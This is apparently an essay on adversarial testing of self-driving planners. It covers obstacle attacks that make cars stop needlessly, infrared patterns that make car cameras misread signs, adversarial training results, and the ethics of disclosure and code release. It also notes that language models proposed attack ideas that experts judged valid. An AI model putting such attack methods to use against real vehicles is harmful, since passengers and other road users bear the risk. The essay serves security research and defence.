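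Training on unrealistic attacks may also give a planner a new form of the overcaution that PlanFuzz looks for. If neighbouring cars swerve towards its vehicle in every training scene, the planner may learn to brake whenever a car drifts slightly within its own lane.

Nie and colleagues build their attacker from a model of ordinary traffic, so that hostile cars still move like cars. ADV-0 also starts from ordinary traffic and aims for an attacker that chooses each path with a probability proportional to

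P₀ × exp(−J / τ)

P₀ is how likely the path is in ordinary traffic, and J is the score the planner would get against it. The value of τ determines how strongly the attacker favours damaging paths. If one path is 100 times rarer than another, the attacker will choose both equally often only if the rarer path lowers the planner's score by 4.6 × τ more than the other does, since ln 100 is about 4.6.

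In experiments with ADV-0, a τ of 0.1 worked best. When τ was close to zero, the attacker chose the worst case every time and the planner learned less, probably because the attacks overwhelmed it early in training. With τ at 5, the attacks were close to random and exposed few weaknesses.

PlanFuzz's planning invariants could define the permitted set A for roadside objects, because they describe scenes in which the car should keep going. Training on those scenes would penalize the planner for every needless stop, but neither 2026 study tried this.

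### Gains and losses in the two studies

The table compares planners with and without adversarial training. In scenes with "recorded" traffic, the other vehicles repeat what they did on a real road. Higher scores and lower crash rates are better.

| Method | Test | Without adversarial training | With adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | Hard scenes, hostile traffic | Score 71.71 | Score 74.53 |
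| Nie and colleagues | Hard scenes, recorded traffic | Score 77.45 | Score 80.05 |
| Nie and colleagues | Rare interactions | Score 34.89 | Score 40.70 |
| Nie and colleagues | Ordinary scenes, recorded traffic | Score 91.23 | Score 91.24 |
| Nie and colleagues | Ordinary scenes, traffic that reacts | Score 90.04 | Score 90.71 |
| ADV-0 | Hostile traffic from ADV-0's attacker | Crash rate 37.4% | Crash rate 28.9% |
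| ADV-0 | Hostile traffic from simple rules | Crash rate 31.0% | Crash rate 21.7% |
| ADV-0 | Recorded traffic | Crash rate 20.9% | Crash rate 15.9% |

Nie and colleagues' gains are modest but probably real. On hard scenes with recorded traffic, the score rose by 2.6 points, while repeated training runs differed by only about 0.4. Scores on ordinary scenes did not fall.

The overall score, however, hides losses in progress and comfort. When Nie and colleagues also ran the hard scenes with simulated traffic that was not hostile, the trained planner's collision score improved from 89.15 to 93.38, but its progress score fell from 87.93 to 83.60 and its comfort score from 99.26 to 95.22. Trading progress for safety may be good for a passenger, but it is a poor exchange for an operator worried about attackers who want to cause delay.

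Ordinary driving also suffered when the researchers removed the part of the method that penalises the planner for driving worse than the original in normal traffic or drifting too far from the original's behaviour. Without it, the score on ordinary scenes with reacting traffic was 88.60, lower than before any adversarial training, and the score on hard scenes was only 0.15 points higher than with the full method.

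A planner trained against the average attack, without emphasis on the worst ones, scored 76.80 on the hard scenes. This was again below the original planner, so exposure to attacks doesn't automatically improve a planner.

The method also affects how much computing the training takes. Nie and colleagues trained the attacker first, then kept it fixed while they trained the planner. Alternating between training the two used 2.35 times as much computing, and one of three runs failed.

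The ADV-0 figures are averages over six learning algorithms, and the comparison group trained only on recorded traffic. The adversarially trained planners crashed less often than that group, both in ordinary traffic and under attack. But the planners performed poorly to begin with, and even after adversarial training they crashed in about one in six scenes with recorded traffic. Some of those crashes may be artefacts, since a recorded car can't brake for the car under test. A commercial planner has far less room for improvement, so its gains could be much smaller.

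ADV-0 also improved two existing planners, PlanTF and SMART. PlanTF's crash rate fell from 35.7 to 26.3 per cent, and SMART's from 39.6 to 30.5 per cent. Both completed more of their routes, presumably because fewer trips ended in a crash, although the study reports some loss of efficiency.

Neither study shows that adversarial training can keep a car from halting between two boxes. ADV-0 comes closer, because its attacks are designed to lower the planner's overall score, not only to cause collisions. Some of them made the car stall at a junction.

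Adversarial training has helped real machines withstand attacks on their sensors. The drones and rovers tested in *SpecGuard* (Dash, Chan and Pattabiraman, 2024) recovered from more than 90 per cent of such attacks, with a performance overhead of up to about 15 per cent.

### Failures that random tests miss

Searching for the worst case can also find failures that random tests miss. In 2023 Sadeghi tuned two planners until neither had a collision in 100 random trials of each simulated scenario. The trials included typical perception errors, generated by a model of an existing detector's errors.

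A search program found perception errors that caused a collision in all five scenarios, despite good scores for perception quality. In one left turn, the car crashed even though the simulated perception system missed a vehicle in only 1 of 390 detections and misplaced vehicles by an average of 6 cm.

Small random changes to the errors usually prevented the collision, so these failures were isolated, like potholes in an otherwise smooth road. Random testing is poor at finding potholes. If a planner fails with probability p in each trial, the chance that it passes 100 independent trials is

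(1 − p)¹⁰⁰

For a failure that occurs once in 1,000 trials, this is about 90 per cent. An engineer would need roughly 3,000 trials for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once, whereas a large robotaxi fleet probably makes 1,000 left turns in well under an hour.

Finding an isolated failure doesn't show how often such failures will happen. Sadeghi could not calculate their total probability, and pointed out that for the same reason nobody could show it was acceptably low. Random trials are the better way to estimate how often common failures occur. A search can find a failure and sometimes reveal its cause, so Sadeghi recommends adding worst-case analysis to other tests.

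Isolated failures are also of little use to most attackers, because they depend on very precise errors. The flaws in Apollo and Autoware were much broader, and even placing obstacles at random exposed all nine.

So random testing may be enough to find many of the flaws that an attacker could exploit with a box, provided that the tests count a needless stop as a failure. Tests that record only collisions would miss these flaws, even with more trials.

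Broad flaws and isolated failures also need different repairs. Engineers can trace a broad flaw to a rule or a threshold and change it. Retraining a planner on one isolated failure may remove it but leave others nearby, so engineers would have to run the search again after each repair.

### Changes to planners in service

It is not publicly known whether an obstacle attack has ever led a company to change a planner in commercial service. The seven Apollo flaws were still present in version 6.0, but Baidu released that version before Wan and colleagues published their paper, so their presence there doesn't show how Baidu responded to the findings.

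Incidents on the road have changed planners in service. The construction-zone recall is one example. In another, Waymo's cars hit chains, gates and similar barriers, without injuring anyone. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) states that the company had already identified the problem and was updating its software when the US road-safety regulator opened an inquiry in May 2024, citing seven such collisions. By 26 December 2024, the whole fleet had a version that made these collisions much less likely.

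Neither filing mentions a published attack. This is only weak evidence that research had no influence, because engineers could have added an attack to their private tests without having a reason to mention it in a recall document.

The filings show that Waymo can find and repair some failures without outside researchers. It learned of the construction-zone problem from events on the road and had updated the affected cars six weeks after the seven incidents in the Bay Area. A car that waits beside two boxes until somebody moves them leaves much less evidence of a fault than a collision or a drive through a closed lane, so a company is more likely to learn something new from outside research on needless stops.

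## What researchers publish, withhold and report to makers

Wan and colleagues published PlanFuzz's code and videos of the attacks on a public website. It's unclear whether they warned Baidu or the Autoware Foundation before publishing. Neither their discussion of possible repairs nor UC Irvine's press release (2022) mentions a report to either developer. Eight of the nine flaws had no quick repair, so a warning might have changed little in the short term. But Baidu was already running robotaxis, and a warning would have given it a reason to check the vehicles.

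### Who heard first

The same laboratory had warned makers about an earlier attack. In 2021 Ningfei Wang, then a doctoral student, presented 3D-printed objects, including a traffic cone, whose shape hid them from both the camera and the lidar software of a self-driving car, so the car might drive straight into them. According to UC Irvine's *New Security Threat for Self-Driving Cars* (2021), the researchers had told 31 companies by 20 May 2021, around the time of the presentation, and 19 had said they were investigating. People from Baidu Research and NVIDIA Research had worked on the study.

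The article doesn't report when the first company was warned, which could have been months or days before the talk. Either way, there was no good fix yet. With the defences the team had tried, the attack still succeeded 66 per cent of the time.

Qi Alfred Chen, who leads the laboratory, later wrote in *On the Cyber-Physical Security of Connected and Autonomous Driving Systems* (2023) that disclosures from all its work had led more than 30 companies to start investigations. According to a UC Irvine profile of Chen, some of these companies confirmed they were working on fixes. Neither source links the companies to PlanFuzz, and the number may mostly reflect the cone disclosures, since it is close to 31.

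In *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025), Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues projected infrared patterns on to traffic signs. People can't see the patterns, but many car cameras can, and the software then misreads the sign. This deceives a sensor, so it isn't an obstacle attack, but it raises the same questions about disclosure. The team told the carmakers Mercedes and Tesla, the driver-assistance company Mobileye, and the camera-sensor makers Sony and OnSemi, and sent them a proposed defence.

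Telling companies at several points in the supply chain was sensible, because the weakness comes partly from a hardware choice. An infrared filter would block the pattern, but it costs money and makes the camera worse in low light, so many makers leave it out. Zimmer and colleagues had tested only open-source models and datasets, so they could warn the five companies that their products might be vulnerable, but each company had to check for itself.

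### Releasing the code

Few researchers in this field publish their code. Chen counted 34 papers on attacks and defences for self-driving AI at security conferences and found that researchers had released source code for only seven. Chen considers this a scientific gap rather than a sensible precaution. Chen's laboratory has continued to publish its own code. For a 2026 attack on drones that follow a person by camera, Chen's website links to the code, the data and a Docker image, a package that lets other people run the software without setting it up.

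Withholding code makes it harder to compare defences, which anyone choosing one for a car would want to do. Zimmer and colleagues couldn't compare their defence with three earlier ones because the code was either unavailable or impossible to adapt to a new attack.

Zimmer and colleagues released their code and a set of infrared sign images. Their equipment costs less than $50 and the program calculates a pattern in about four minutes, so with the release, people who couldn't have written the program could carry out the attack. PlanFuzz, by contrast, needs the planner's source code, which outsiders usually don't have. Reviewers who asked only whether a team had released an "attack tool" would treat the two alike.

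Withholding details is also becoming less effective. Zhang and colleagues reviewed sensor attacks, described 12 attack ideas that earlier researchers had overlooked, and tested three of them on recorded driving data. They also had three language models analyse published attack papers. Experts checked the stronger attacks that the models proposed and judged 80 to 100 per cent of them valid.

Nobody carried out those attacks, so "valid" means only that they made sense to an expert. But the models, including Grok 3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are far behind those of late 2026. If a paper describes a method clearly but leaves out the code, a current model can probably write much of it. Withholding a measurement that the researchers made on a particular vehicle gives better protection, because a model can't work it out from the text.

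### Weighing misuse or only mentioning it

Wan and colleagues discuss misuse at some length, but they describe motives and dangerous places to show why their study matters. A researcher who presents an attack has to convince reviewers that somebody would want to carry it out, and the more plausible the misuse, the stronger the paper looks. The main text has no section on ethics, and Wan and colleagues don't use the same facts to consider whether they should withhold anything.

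Nie and colleagues acknowledge possible misuse in their impact statement, as does ADV-0, which trained planners against hostile traffic in 2026. That is a start, but such a statement takes little effort. Researchers give better evidence that they weighed the risk when they do something they would otherwise not have done, such as delaying a release or building a defence.

By that standard, Zimmer and colleagues did more than most. They warned companies and developed a detector that counts the shapes in an image of a sign, since their patterns add many small ones. The detector cut the attack's success rate to about 2 per cent on images from a stationary camera, but the attack still succeeded 25 per cent of the time on images from a moving car. In their ethics section, they describe the precautions they took during the trials and say that they wanted to raise awareness and encourage defences.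 But they released the code while the best available defence was still weak in the conditions closest to real driving. That may have been the right decision, since other researchers can now improve the detector, but they should have justified it separately.

Formal ethics review can also miss the main risk. Zhang and colleagues obtained approval from an institutional review board, which protects research participants, before they asked 15 security experts to fill in a questionnaire. The experts faced almost no danger. The 12 new attack ideas could affect far more people, but a board of this kind would not normally consider people outside the study.

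Research on hacking agents shows a similar pattern on a larger scale. In *Recognition Without Mitigation*, Happe and Cito (2026) audited 54 papers that present AI agents that can break into computer systems.

| What the researchers reported | Share of the 54 papers |
|---|---|
| Precautions to keep the agent from doing damage in their own tests | 91% |
| Some statement on ethics | 68% |
| Possible misuse | 57% |
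| A separate ethics section | 37% |
| A concrete measure against misuse | 15% |
| An explicit weighing of harm and benefit, with a decision to publish | 7% |

Researchers were about four times as likely to mention misuse as to report a concrete measure against it. They mentioned misuse more often when they released their code or prompts (70 per cent) than when they didn't (44 per cent), so those who mentioned it were no more likely to withhold these materials.

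These percentages don't apply to obstacle research, because boxes don't spread as software does. The audit also covers only what researchers wrote down, and some may have warned a company privately. But Chen found a comparable imbalance in research on self-driving AI, where only 14.3 per cent of existing work proposed a defence, compared with 49 per cent in drone security.

### Conference rules and the Menlo Report

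Security conferences have begun to demand more. Happe and Cito compared the 2026 rules of six of them.

| Conference | Separate ethics section | Analysis of benefit and harm | Measures against harm | Discussion of dual use | Telling the maker about a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| USENIX Security | Required | Required | Required | Conditional | Conditional |
| IEEE S&P | Required | Conditional | Conditional | No rule | Conditional |
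| ACM CCS | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional |
| NDSS | Conditional | Required | Conditional | No rule | Conditional |
| IEEE EuroS&P | No rule | Required | No rule | No rule | No rule |
| ACM AsiaCCS | No rule | No rule | No rule | No rule | No rule |

"Conditional" covers rules that apply only in some cases and practices that a conference encourages but does not require. All six conferences can reject a paper that handles ethics badly, including AsiaCCS, which gives authors only a sentence or two of guidance.

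USENIX Security has the most demanding rules. Researchers must identify who could gain or lose from the work, weigh the harms and explain why they went ahead. They must also list their measures against harm or, if they have none, the remaining risks. NDSS, where Wan and colleagues presented PlanFuzz in 2022, now expects authors to address the negative consequences "of both conducting and publishing their research", so a paper like theirs would need to say more today.

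Four of the six conferences refer authors to the Menlo Report, which sets out four ethical principles for computing research. The US Department of Homeland Security published it in 2012.

- Respect for persons generally means asking for consent. A researcher can get it from a test driver, but not from everyone who might be behind the car.
- Beneficence means increasing the benefits of research and reducing its harms, both during the tests and after publication.
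- Justice concerns who receives the benefits and who bears the burdens. Makers and researchers gain most from a published obstacle attack, while passengers and other road users would bear much of the risk.
- Respect for law and public interest covers whether a trial is legal and whether the researchers are open about what they did.

The principles cover what researchers should consider, but not how to weigh a small risk to a cyclist against the benefit of a better planner. Two careful teams could therefore apply them to the same attack and reach different decisions.

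Happe and Cito doubt that the new rules will change much, because researchers can satisfy most of them by writing about harm without preventing any. NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference, began asking for statements on broader impact in 2020 and later moved the question into a checklist for authors. Happe and Cito cite an audit of those statements, which also suggested that a norm alone doesn't make researchers deal with harm. They want conferences to ask directly, in their rules, about the release of code and advice for defenders.

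Obstacle research also appears outside these six conferences. Wu and colleagues presented their attacks on robot arms at ICRA, a robotics conference, so stricter rules at USENIX Security would not have applied to their work.

### When there is no patch to wait for

Coordinated disclosure works best when one company makes the faulty product and can fix it fairly soon. The Zero Day Initiative passes reports of software flaws to their makers, and its *Disclosure Policy* begins with a notice to the vendor. At the same time, the programme may send its parent company's customers filters that give them some protection until the vendor fixes the flaw. With obstacle attacks, there is often no single vendor to notify and no filter to protect users in the meantime.

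Time is the first difficulty. Stanley (2026), in *Re: Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, writes as a coordinator for large open-source projects, which keep a reported flaw secret for at most 90 days. If a repair takes R days and the researchers stay silent for T days, the silence covers this share of the period in which people are exposed:

T / R, up to a maximum of 1

If researchers wait 90 days before publishing a flaw, a patch that takes 60 days will be ready in time. But if engineers need five years to find a planner that is less cautious and just as safe, 90 days covers only about 5 per cent of that period. The researchers could wait longer, but then other engineers who might have helped solve the problem would not know about it for years.

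The number of makers adds a second difficulty. A safety buffer is a design choice that every developer of a planner has to make, and many may have made it too large. An outsider can't tell which ones, because the code of commercial planners is secret. Warning all of them makes a leak more likely. Suppose each company has a 2 per cent chance of letting the details out early. Five companies would keep the secret with a probability of

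0.98⁵ ≈ 0.90

but 31 companies would do so with a probability of only

0.98³¹ ≈ 0.53

The warning would also reach rival companies, which Wan and colleagues list among the possible attackers. Sabotage by a rival is unlikely, but researchers could describe only the type of flaw in a first letter and give the exact conditions to companies that reply.

When makers share a written standard, researchers can send a single report to the group that maintains it. Chen's group found four flaws in a protocol that connected vehicles use to pass each other security certificates. The IEEE 1609 working group, which maintains the standard, acknowledged all four and planned to include remedies in the next version. No shared standard sets the size of a planner's safety buffer, but a standards committee could adopt a test, such as whether a car avoids waiting indefinitely for stationary objects that are wholly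 off the road, and let each maker decide how to meet it.

A report about an overcautious planner may also be delayed. Stanley writes that the projects' processes are "bursting at the seams under the current flood of reports". He was replying to Lucas Holt, who had asked people who publish a flaw to include at least a possible patch. Researchers who can't supply a patch for a design choice can instead supply a scene that reproduces the failure and a rule for judging it, which is what PlanFuzz generates.

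The hardest problem is that the people at risk may have no connection with the product. A patient in an ambulance stuck behind a stopped robotaxi can't update its software or switch it off, as the user of a faulty program could, and isn't a customer whose complaints the company has to fear. The operator may lose only a fare, so its own estimate of the damage is likely to be too low.

Researchers should therefore consider telling others besides the maker, though not all of them need the same facts. A fire service needs to know that roadside objects can trap a car and how to get the car moved, but not where the objects have to stand. A regulator might also need the technical evidence to judge whether the flaw is a safety defect. Chen has given talks on the laboratory's work at General Motors, Toyota and NHTSA, the American road-safety agency, so the laboratory has a way to reach the regulator.

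### Should PlanFuzz have come out in full?

If a review board had considered the PlanFuzz paper in early 2022, before publication, it could have started by asking whether the method was already known. The general idea was known, since anyone could watch a video of a Waymo car stuck beside traffic cones. The exact buffers in Apollo and Autoware were also public because both systems are open source, though few people would have read the code with an attack in mind. The search program and the list of nine flaws were new.

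The board would then ask who could repair the flaws. Baidu could probably patch the suspected coding error. The other eight required redesigning parts of the planner and new tests. Companies that had built their own software on Apollo or Autoware would have to make the changes too.

To defend its software, a developer of either system needs the faulty lines of code and one scene that triggers each flaw. A company with its own planner has little use for Apollo's numbers, but it can use the search program and the planning invariants, the rules that define a needless stop. Leaving out the program and the invariants would remove most of the paper's value for the makers whose cars carry the most passengers.

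Very little in the paper helps only an attacker. The closest is a passage on the flaw that makes Apollo abandon a lane change, where Wan and colleagues explain how a hostile driver should adjust position when the lanes are wider than usual. A developer who knows the planner's threshold doesn't need this advice, so cutting it would have done no harm. But cutting it would also have achieved little, because anyone who knows the threshold can work out the position by subtraction. A list of suitable streets, or of placements that stop a named company's taxis, would be a much clearer case for cutting, but the paper contains neither.

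Last, the board would look at who was exposed to risk during the trials. The attacks on moving cars took place in a simulator, and in the trial with a real vehicle, a person drove on a course set up on a university campus, so the risk to the public was close to nil. Zimmer and colleagues accepted slightly more risk by driving past altered signs, but they kept to 30 km/h or less for safety and took care not to disrupt other traffic.

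The answers differ from one part of the work to another, and so should the decision. The last row of the table is hypothetical.

| Finding | Who can repair it | Reasonable decision |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected coding error in Apollo | Baidu, with a patch | Delay until the patch is ready or 90 days have passed, then publish in full |
| Eight flaws in settings and rules | Both developers, by redesign | Publish in full after a short notice |
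| The PlanFuzz program | Nothing to repair | Publish in full, because it needs the planner's code |
| The same needless stop in a named commercial fleet | The operator | Publish in part: the type of flaw and the evidence for it, but not the positions or places |

The second row is the most debatable. Full publication leaves any car with those settings exposed until somebody redesigns the planner, which may take years. The case for publishing is that the settings were already public and the details add little for someone who only wants to stop a car. Secrecy would mostly have kept engineers elsewhere from learning about the problem.

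That case depends on whether Baidu's robotaxis used the same settings as the open-source version, which the board would not have known. Baidu could have answered that question in reply to a notice. If it had said yes, the eight flaws would have belonged in the last row, at least until Baidu had changed its cars. So a notice can be worth sending even when nobody expects a quick repair.

Testing an adversarial obstacle on a commercial robotaxi in traffic would put the passenger and the drivers behind at risk without their consent, and a stopped car might delay an ambulance. A researcher who wants that evidence should get the operator's agreement and test on a closed road. If the operator refuses, the claim about its cars should stay unproven, because careful publication can't undo the risk to people on the street.
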